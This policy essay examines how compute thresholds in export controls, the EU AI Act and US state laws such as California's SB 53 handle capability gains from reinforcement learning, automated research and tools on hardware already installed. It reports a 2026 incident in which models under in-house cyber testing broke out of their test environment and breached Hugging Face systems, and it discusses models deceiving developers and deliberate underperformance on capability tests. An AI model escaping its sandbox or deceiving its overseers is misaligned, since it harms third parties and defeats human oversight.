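# AI compute rules and capability gains on hardware already installed

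## What compute rules count, and what a laboratory can do with chips it already has

AI compute rules are laws, export controls and proposed agreements that govern artificial intelligence through the computing power it uses. Some restrict who may buy advanced AI chips. Others impose duties on developers that train a model using more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Both kinds are based on the assumption that a large improvement in AI will first show up as a large purchase or training run.

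Suppose a leading laboratory starts no training run bigger than those it has already finished and buys no chips for six months, so an export office has no purchase to review. During that time, its researchers and the AI models that work for them rewrite the training code, give an existing model far more practice on difficult tasks and build better software around it. By the end, the laboratory has a much more capable model.

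Part of this imagined case has already happened. Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which covers a disclosure by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. When Anthropic earlier backed SB 53, a California law on large AI developers, it called 10^26 a starting point for regulation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs barely grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But Anthropic was also securing more chips during this period, so it matches the imagined case in its training runs but not in its chip purchases.

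### Why governments chose compute

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, distinguishes between two meanings of "compute". It can mean the hardware or the number of operations the hardware performs for a job, such as training a model. Operations are usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. A chip's rate in FLOP per second is like a car's speed, and the total FLOP of a training run is like the distance driven.

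Hardware is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but a chip is a physical object that a government can count and keep from a buyer. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide because they need buildings and a lot of electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on how parties could check one another's claims about AI, adds that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Rules that start from the chips therefore need only a few firms to cooperate.

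Counting operations appealed to lawmakers because the count tracked capability. A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers found scaling laws, under which loss falls predictably as developers increase compute, data and model size together. A developer can also estimate the FLOP of a training run before starting it, an auditor can check the figure afterwards, and a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. President Biden set the first such threshold for training compute in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked. The European Union included one in its AI Act in 2024.

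*The Role of Compute Thresholds* warned early on that better algorithms could cut the FLOP an advanced model needs, and recommended using a threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, objected that the new laws largely assumed progress would come from ever larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. Caputo also thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, but its progress has since sped up. Radar Digital reports that the evaluation organisation METR estimates OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Caputo's objection about other sources of progress does not depend on pretraining having stalled.

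### Flow, stock and use

A rule can count the chips a developer acquires, the chips it holds, or the work those chips do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, divides its data the same way, with separate datasets on chip sales, chip owners and chip users (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

Export licences and reports of large sales apply to the flow of chips, meaning those acquired over a period, and take effect at the time of a transaction. They can slow a cluster's growth, but a cluster already in operation needs no further licence to keep running.

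Installed compute is the stock of chips already running and available to a developer. Epoch estimates it in H100-equivalents, a common unit based on an Nvidia chip. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under a million for Meta's superintelligence laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The uncertainty is wide, and DeepMind's range, for example, is 1 million to 2.5 million.

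OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave. A register of chip owners would list most of their compute under other companies' names, and a laboratory can add to its compute by signing a lease, without any chips being sold. Installed compute therefore has to include rented chips. It is also less concentrated than chip manufacturing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably had less than half.

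Use means what the chips are doing. A developer divides its compute among final training runs, tests of research ideas (experiment compute), safety work and inference, which means running a finished model for customers or its own staff. A training-compute threshold is already a rule on use, but a narrow one, because it applies to the training of one model at a time. The usual estimate of training compute includes only the final pretraining run and leaves out the test runs before it and the further training after it, although the EU's definition is broader.

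Much of a laboratory's activity falls outside such a narrow count. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its rated speed. At 40% of that rate, 1.19 million of them would perform 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days. No developer could put every chip on one run, since the chips sit at different sites and many of them serve customers. But a laboratory with a fleet of that size can do a great deal of work without a training run near record size.

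Some proposals for compute-use reporting would cover a broader range of uses. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its workloads in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) and separate research that raises capabilities from everything else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three measures for public release: compute allocation, the share of research that AI performs, and the quality of human oversight of AI agents.

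Two other kinds of rule do not depend on the size of any training run. Internal deployment rules cover a model's use inside the company that built it, often before or without a public release. Entity-based rules apply to a company because of its size, spending or activity, whichever models it trains.

### Ways to raise capability on installed compute

Researchers and developers describe at least six ways to get more capability out of the same chips:

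- Better training methods: new algorithms, model designs and code yield a more capable model from the same number of FLOP, which is a gain in algorithmic efficiency.
- More reinforcement learning on an existing model: after pretraining, the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and learns to favour whatever scored well.
- Better data made by models: current models write examples, worked solutions and practice environments from which the next model learns.
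- Longer reasoning at inference: a finished model spends more computation on each question, so it can try several approaches and check its work.
- Better tools around the model: developers connect it to search, to code execution and to "scaffolding", which is software that organises long tasks, and the model itself stays the same.
- Many copies doing research: the laboratory runs its best model in parallel as a research workforce that looks for gains by all the other routes.

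Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without improving its pretraining loss. Three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Radar Digital, which gives these figures, notes that the test settings differed between models, so a gap of three points may mean little. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss misses such gains because it reflects the model before reinforcement learning has taught it to write code or solve science problems.

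A broader trend is also consistent with capability gains on existing hardware. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But chip fleets were also growing quickly. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so the timing alone cannot show how much of the gain would have occurred on fixed hardware.

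Using copies of a model as researchers is the newest of the six routes, and forecasts of rapid progress rely mostly on it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large such a workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and models have produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens per attempt on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives twenty million researcher-days of work every day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the low end of their estimate is two million. They assume that a model as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than present models do, and they do not suggest that such a model exists yet.

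Existing models can handle parts of AI research. With each new release, Anthropic asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open-ended trial, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, using 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules for the agents, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

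Most of these routes draw on the same chips. Time spent on reinforcement learning or on running AI researchers is taken from serving customers, so a laboratory that cannot buy hardware has to choose between them. It does have room to shift compute toward research. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development and inference. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with two imaginary companies, one devoting 66% of its compute to capabilities research and the other 20%. A company that moved from the lower share to the higher would more than triple its research compute without adding chips. Each chip can also do more work. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

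### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from roughly matching human researchers to far surpassing them. A slow takeoff might take decades, and a fast one months. In a software-driven fast takeoff, more capable AI produces better software, which makes AI more capable still, so capability rises rapidly while the stock of chips stays about the same. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the field had not reached recursive self-improvement and might never reach it, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

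The mechanism is a loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and more skilled research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Hardware can feed a similar loop, since AI already helps to design chips, but manufacturing and construction slow each cycle. Chan and colleagues stress that a laboratory can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas improved hardware usually takes years to make and install. Software progress is also delayed, because a large training run can last three months or more and experiments need compute too.

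A limit on chip sales makes next year's cluster smaller than it would have been. If most of the capability gain comes before that cluster is built, the limit does not affect the hardware that produced the gain. Legislation also has slow steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that human decision-making and institutional schedules do not keep up with faster technology. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A regulator that waits for a takeoff to begin before drafting a rule may face similar delays at every stage.

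### The argument in three premises

The case against relying on purchase rules and training thresholds comes down to three claims:

1. Large gains in capability are possible on fixed hardware.
2. Rules on chip purchases and on the size of training runs do not respond to those gains.
3. Rules on the use of compute, on internal deployment or on data-centre sites would respond in time.

Premise 1 is about technology, and much of what it claims depends on the word "large". Everyone agrees that software improves, but people disagree about whether it can keep improving quickly without more chips. The answer depends largely on whether useful experiments must grow along with the models they are meant to improve.

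Premise 2 depends as much on how the rules are written as on engineering. Two rules with the same compute threshold can cover different models if one counts only pretraining and the other also counts later training. A developer may also have duties, triggered by an earlier, larger model, that extend to whatever it builds next. In that case, the developer is already subject to the rule when the capability gains come.

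Premise 3 requires that the thing a rule measures changes when capability rises on fixed hardware, and that the regulator learns of the change in time to act. Chan and colleagues propose standard reports on how far AI has automated a company's research, outside evaluation of models before internal deployment, and closer oversight of the data centres where automated research runs, with the option of pausing particular workloads.

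The premises can fail separately, and the remedy differs in each case. If software gains on fixed hardware are small, limits on chips and on large runs remain mostly effective. If the gains are large but a well-drafted threshold still covers them, governments need only amend their existing rules. The hardest case is when the first two premises hold and the third fails, because capability would then rise on hardware already in place and none of the proposed rules would detect it soon enough.

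## Testing whether a rule applies when no chips are bought and no record run begins

Whether a compute rule reaches the laboratory in the imagined six months depends on a few lines of drafting, usually in the definitions. Four questions bring those lines out:

1. What event sets the rule off?
2. Who must notice the event, and must they tell anyone?
3. What does the rule add up, and for what unit: a chip, a model, a site or a company?
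4. Does the duty last, or does it end with the sale or the model that started it?

For capability gains on installed hardware, which training a rule counts and whether it keeps a running total often matter more than whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, which is what people usually compare. For example, a model might use 6 × 10^25 FLOP in pretraining and another 5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning a year later. A law with a 10^26 threshold would apply to this model if it kept a running total, because the sum is 1.1 × 10^26, but not if it counted only pretraining.

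### US chip export controls

The US Commerce Department requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries. It has revised the lists of chips and destinations several times since October 2022, but the basic trigger is still a listed chip crossing a border or changing hands abroad. Exporters have to check the chip's performance and the buyer's identity before shipment to see whether the rule applies, and nobody totals the computation the chip does afterwards.

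Export controls did not apply to the chips an American laboratory bought or rented at home, even when it was still buying, because those chips never left the country. The controls affect a foreign laboratory when it tries to add chips or replace failed ones. Some duties continue after a chip is delivered. A licence can carry conditions, and the regulations treat a change of user or purpose within the same foreign country as a transfer. But those duties concern who holds the chip and whether, for example, an army uses it. A licensed owner that gets three times as much out of each chip does not have to report the gain.

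In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have extended export controls to the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the weights secure.

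A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. This lets the EU apply its systemic-risk rules to a capable model trained with little compute, provided that the Commission or its panel of independent experts notices the model.

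The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 settle most of what counts toward the total. They treat anything a developer does to its model after the main pretraining run begins as part of the same model, so reinforcement learning added two years later still counts, as does compute used to generate synthetic training data. A company that modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible for the result when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If one company released a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and another used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train it further, the second company would take on duties of its own.

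The Act applies to models placed on the EU market, which leaves some doubt about models that a developer keeps to itself.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 was the first American state law of this kind. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A "frontier developer" is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of," such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

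Under that definition, a developer is covered by the law as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26. The definition also covers anyone who *has trained* a frontier model, and it sets no date on which that status lapses. A laboratory that passed the threshold in 2025 is therefore still a frontier developer in a year when it trains nothing large.

However, most of the duties apply only to a developer's frontier models. According to the National Law Review, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, and Sidley's copy of the bill mentions assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of frontier models. A frontier developer that releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP does not have to publish a transparency report on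 it, however capable the model is.

To count as a developer, a person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power *themselves* to meet the threshold. A startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's very large open model therefore does not become a frontier developer. The same condition would let a well-funded laboratory start from someone else's large open model, add 9 × 10^25 FLOP of its own, and stay outside the law.

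Lawmakers made SB 53 narrow on purpose. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue test, then set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. A later analysis by the committee lists amendments that excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who counts as a developer. No California official can change the definitions alone. Instead, the Department of Technology must review them every year and send recommendations to the legislature, with the first report due by January 1, 2027.

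Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the yearly review as a way to keep the law from applying too broadly, since cheaper computing and heavy investment would push more and more developers over a fixed threshold. At the time, the possibility that leading models might fall below the threshold got less attention.

New York and Illinois followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by SB 53. New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also counted a smaller model as a frontier model if it was distilled from one, meaning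 trained on its outputs, and the compute for doing so cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's text.

Similar laws may count compute differently, so anyone applying the four questions in New York or Illinois has to check that state's own definition to see whether later training adds to the total and whether distillation counts.

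### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's order of October 2023 had two triggers for reporting. The first applied to companies developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. They had to report on the training, on who held the weights and on safety tests. The second applied to anyone who acquired, developed or *possessed* a large computing cluster, who had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory reach 10^20 operations per second.

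That is about 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% of its rated speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The duty depended on possessing the cluster, so it would have applied throughout the imagined six months. The government would have learned where the capacity was, but not how it was being used. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

| Rule | What sets it off | Who must notice | What it adds up | Whether the duty lasts |
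|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | A listed chip is exported or changes hands abroad | The exporter | Performance of the chip | Licence conditions can follow the chip |
| EU AI Act | A model passes 10^25 FLOP, or the Commission designates it | The developer, who notifies within two weeks; otherwise the Commission | All training of one model, including synthetic data | Yes, through the model's life |
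| California SB 53 | A developer trains, or starts to train, a model above 10^26 | The developer | The original run and later training of one model | The developer's status lasts; most duties cover only its frontier models |
| New York RAISE Act | A model above 10^26 | The developer | Close to California's count; check distillation | Close to California |
| Illinois law | A frontier model as the state defines it | The developer | Depends on the state's definition | Depends on the state's definition |
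| 2023 executive order (revoked) | A model above 10^26, or possession of a large cluster | The developer or the cluster's holder | Training of one model; peak speed of one site | The cluster duty lasted while someone held the cluster |

### Four ways to improve without buying chips

The table can now take the kinds of progress that the imagined laboratory made.

**More reinforcement learning on an old model.** The EU and California both count a model's cumulative training compute, so further reinforcement learning can push an old model over the threshold. Running at 40% of rated speed, a twentieth of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could add 2 × 10^25 FLOP to a model in about ten days. Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently than that, so the actual time would be longer. If the model was already over the threshold, the developer must treat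 the improved version as a covered model too, and California requires a new transparency report when a substantially modified version is released.

The compute count starts from zero when a developer trains a new model. At 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the model falls under the EU Act but outside SB 53. At 9 × 10^24, it falls outside both, unless the Commission designates it. Distillation makes this case harder because the small model gains abilities that came from training the large one. The EU count would include the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, but not the compute used to train the teacher. SB 53 counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model", and a newly trained student is not obviously a modification of its teacher.

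No rule in the table counts the operations a model performs during inference, so a laboratory could double the number of AI agents doing its research without raising any total. The exception is in Europe, where those operations count if the agents are writing training data for the next model. SB 53's provisions on internal use also apply, but only if the agents are copies of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

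**Better tools with no training.** New software around a model adds nothing to any compute total. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to addressing this. Its signatories agree to update their risk report on a covered model when extra tools or more inference compute materially change what it can do.

| Rule | More reinforcement learning | New model below the line | Heavier internal inference | Better tools |
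|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| EU AI Act | Adds to the total | Outside, unless designated | Counts only if it makes training data | Adds nothing; the code calls for an updated report on covered models |
| California SB 53 | Adds to the total | Outside | Adds nothing; risk assessments cover frontier models | Adds nothing |
| New York and Illinois | As California, if the definition matches | Outside; check distillation | Check the duties on internal use | Adds nothing |
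| 2023 executive order | Cluster report only, unless the model passed 10^26 | Cluster report only | Cluster report only | Cluster report only |

Export controls do not respond to capability gains on fixed hardware, but the training thresholds in the EU Act and SB 53 do respond to gains from reinforcement learning, which is one of the main routes. A leading developer has also probably trained at least one model above 10^26 operations already, and if copies of that model do the research, the research is itself internal use of a frontier model. The thresholds do not capture gains that move into a different model, whose compute count starts from zero, or gains that come from inference and tools.

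A second weakness is timing. SB 53's transparency report is due at deployment, so a laboratory could improve a covered model for months before it had to report publicly on the new version. The law would apply throughout, but the regulator might not learn promptly that the model had changed.

### The models under 10^26

Anthropic's disclosure of December 4, 2026 showed that new models often fall below the threshold. Most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, were under 10^26 FLOP, many by a wide margin.

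SB 53 counts a running total of training compute, so a company figure for pretraining alone would prove little about whether the law applies. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish later clarified that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. On that basis, the models fall below SB 53's threshold when compute is counted by a method close to the law's own.

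Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders can't tell which ones are below the threshold or by how much. "Most" also allows for the largest models being above it. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov argues that the statement fits a split in which Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10^26, while several earlier Opus models used less. This is an outsider's inference from prices and loss curves, but it is consistent with what the company said. If it is right, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 and its strongest models remain frontier models, but the law does not cover the tier just below them.

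Two questions also remain about how to count compute. Developers sometimes continue pretraining an existing model and release the result under a new name, and a proper running total would include the compute used for the earlier versions. California's count may also be lower than the EU's, which includes the compute for synthetic data, so a model could exceed 10^26 under the EU's count but not under California's.

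Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it put no limit on the pace of its internal research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Such a developer would resemble the laboratory imagined in this section, and Kaplan's own company could become one. Kaplan adds that compute would still matter a great deal for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

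But developers have not given up on large runs. 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov guesses that this run would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, fifteen times California's threshold. As long as the best model comes from the biggest run, a high threshold will cover the leading model but miss developers who match last year's leading model with less compute. Nesov estimates that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods that became available in 2026 give about a threefold gain, a model as good as Fable 5 would now take about 10^26 FLOP, almost exactly California's threshold.

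Capability gains on installed hardware could undermine some plans for international agreements more than SB 53. backslashN cites Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances, on the reasoning that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. The less compute a frontier model needs, the more unmonitored clusters are large enough to build one. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which the disclosure does not reveal.

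### The Hugging Face incident

According to IT之家, McCandlish wrote that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, outside regulation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) describes the incident. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of some of its models in-house, the models broke out of the test environment and breached some of Hugging Face's systems.

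Herbosch and Hannes Bastians find that the hack was reportable under the EU Act, and OpenAI disclosed it to the Commission's AI Office. But Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

McCandlish's explanation may be incomplete, because "reporting threshold" can mean two things in SB 53. A compute threshold determines which models the law covers, and a harm threshold determines which incidents must be reported. As enacted in 2025, the law makes a loss of control reportable when it causes death or bodily injury. Other reportable incidents must involve either harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. An intrusion into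 a company's servers that injured nobody would probably not qualify on any of these grounds, even if the model had used 10^27 FLOP.

California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of its broader predecessor, SB 1047, was a mistake. But SB 1047 also used 10^26 operations as its main threshold, along with a training cost above $100 million. It would have covered more incidents because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways that raised the risk of serious harm.

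Amending a law to lower its compute threshold to 10^25 would cover more models, but the next such hack might still go unreported. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in autumn 2026 seems to have had this problem. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that the bill's risk threshold came directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. Mowshowitz thinks the complaints that the threshold is too high are valid, and cites Hugging Face as an example of the risks.

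### The dispute over 10^25

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the training-compute threshold for large developers' models to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, although it cannot see their figures, so the lower threshold would cover more of its models. IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers this reasonable.

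David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the proposed compute threshold would cover companies far from the frontier. In an October 17 post, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30 he added that compliance has fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb more easily than a small firm, so a safety law could protect the companies it was meant to restrain. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives the comparison behind his objection: leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff.

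Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison. If models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, then 10^25 is more than a tenth of what they used. A threshold set at a hundredth of the largest run's compute can still be close to what the most efficient capable model used.

Sacks's worry about startups depends on what 10^25 FLOP costs. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would take about seven million hours to perform that much computation, which would cost about $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A university group or new startup couldn't afford that, but a well-funded young company could. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold already covers more than a handful of leading companies, though far from most of Silicon Valley. But Sacks's objection is about what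 happens "eventually", and falling prices bring more firms over a fixed threshold each year.

A revenue condition can reduce the burden that a lower compute threshold would place on small developers. SB 53's heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a startup with $20 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would avoid them even if California cut its compute threshold tenfold. The startup would still have to publish transparency reports, unless the legislature applied the revenue test to those as well.

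Lowering the compute limit also helps only for a limited time. If efficiency tripled every year, roughly the gain Nesov guesses for 2026, a tenfold cut in the limit would offset about two years of progress.

### Rules that start from the company

An entity-based rule applies based on facts about the company rather than a particular model. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for such a rule and suggested that duties begin when a company's yearly spending on AI research and development passes a level such as $1 billion. They argued that many of the risks come from how a developer works, including what it does with unreleased models, and that one model's training compute is a poor guide to those practices.

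Such a rule still covers the imagined laboratory. The company buys no chips and starts no record run, but it continues to pay its researchers and the rent on its clusters, so its spending stays above the threshold. It cannot escape the rule by training a more efficient model or distilling an old one. Startups that spend a few million dollars stay well below the threshold.

SB 53 is already partly entity-based, but it applies its tests in the wrong order for this purpose. It considers a company's revenue only after the company has trained a model above 10^26 operations. A developer that reached the frontier without passing that threshold would have no obligations under the law, even with revenue of $50 billion. A revenue test could also miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had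 a product to sell. Spending is a better measure for that kind of company, although accountants can disagree about what counts as AI research in a firm that also runs a search engine or a cloud business.

The main drawback of a rule based on a company's spending is that it applies all the time. It identifies which companies have duties, but not when their models have become more capable, because spending looks much the same whether or not the models improve sharply that month. The rule therefore needs a second trigger, such as a test result or a report on how the company uses its compute.

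### Capability tests

A capability test directly measures what a compute threshold estimates. Legislators could require extra safeguards once a model can, for example, carry out a cyberattack on its own, whether the ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or better tools. The EU AI Act is based on this idea, since its legal category is models with high-impact capabilities, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them.

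Anthropic's draft federal bill would use capability at a later stage. Cimino explained that the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, relying on an independent evaluator's assessment. Mowshowitz objects that in an emergency the government should be able to stop the model first and argue afterwards. The effectiveness of a capability trigger is also limited by the evaluator's access and independence. Mowshowitz points out that the laboratory would pick the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only observer inside the company.

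A developer can estimate FLOP before training a model but can test what the model can do only once it exists. If a capability test determines who falls under the law, every developer has to run it, including the small ones the law is meant to spare. Results also vary with the tools and the number of attempts that testers allow, so a model that passes in March may fail in June when run with better software.

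Deliberate underperformance is a smaller worry for broad capability scores than for some other measures. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a company can make its pretraining loss look worse with almost no downside, but can lower a combined capability score only by damaging its product or by lying, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie. This argument applies to general ability, which customers pay for, and is less reassuring about narrow dangerous skills that few customers want.

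California may move further away from compute as the basis for its rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards on all AI companies, independent testing through training, development and deployment, and a state power to cap recursive self-improvement. Testing during development would come earlier than a transparency report at release, and a cap on self-improvement would apply to the activity itself. The recommendations are not yet law. Standards for all AI companies would also strengthen Sacks's objection, since no filter would limit which companies they cover.

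### Thresholds as a cheap filter

The best argument for keeping a compute threshold is that it is easy to administer. When the California Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, and a small company can establish that it isn't covered without hiring an evaluator.

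Compute is harder for outsiders to verify than its supporters tend to assume. Laboratories usually keep their totals secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's totals had a downside. Outsiders had been overestimating them until December 2026. Only an auditor with access to the logs can check a total, whereas anyone can read a listed company's revenue.

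A compute threshold can miss dangerous models or catch harmless ones, and the two errors have different consequences. If crossing the threshold requires only a short notification, setting it low does little damage, and the law can reserve testing and audits for models that a closer review identifies. If crossing it triggers the full set of duties at once, every tenfold cut in the threshold imposes real costs on firms that pose little risk. Much of the dispute over the 10^25 threshold is about the second kind of law. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limited scope but says that its value depends on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

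To address these loopholes, a law should count compute across versions of a model and include compute used for synthetic data and distillation. It should cover any company above a set level of spending, whatever the size of its runs, and let a regulator designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, as the Commission can. Small developers would still be able to determine with one calculation that they are not covered. The compute total would still not rise when a laboratory gives an existing model better tools or runs more copies of it, so large companies would also have to test their models periodically, and not only when a new model appears.

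## Estimating how far software can raise capability on a fixed cluster

A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. If that continues, a laboratory can match the capability of its 10^26 FLOP model a year later with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes the same cluster five days. After two years it needs about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which takes less than a day.

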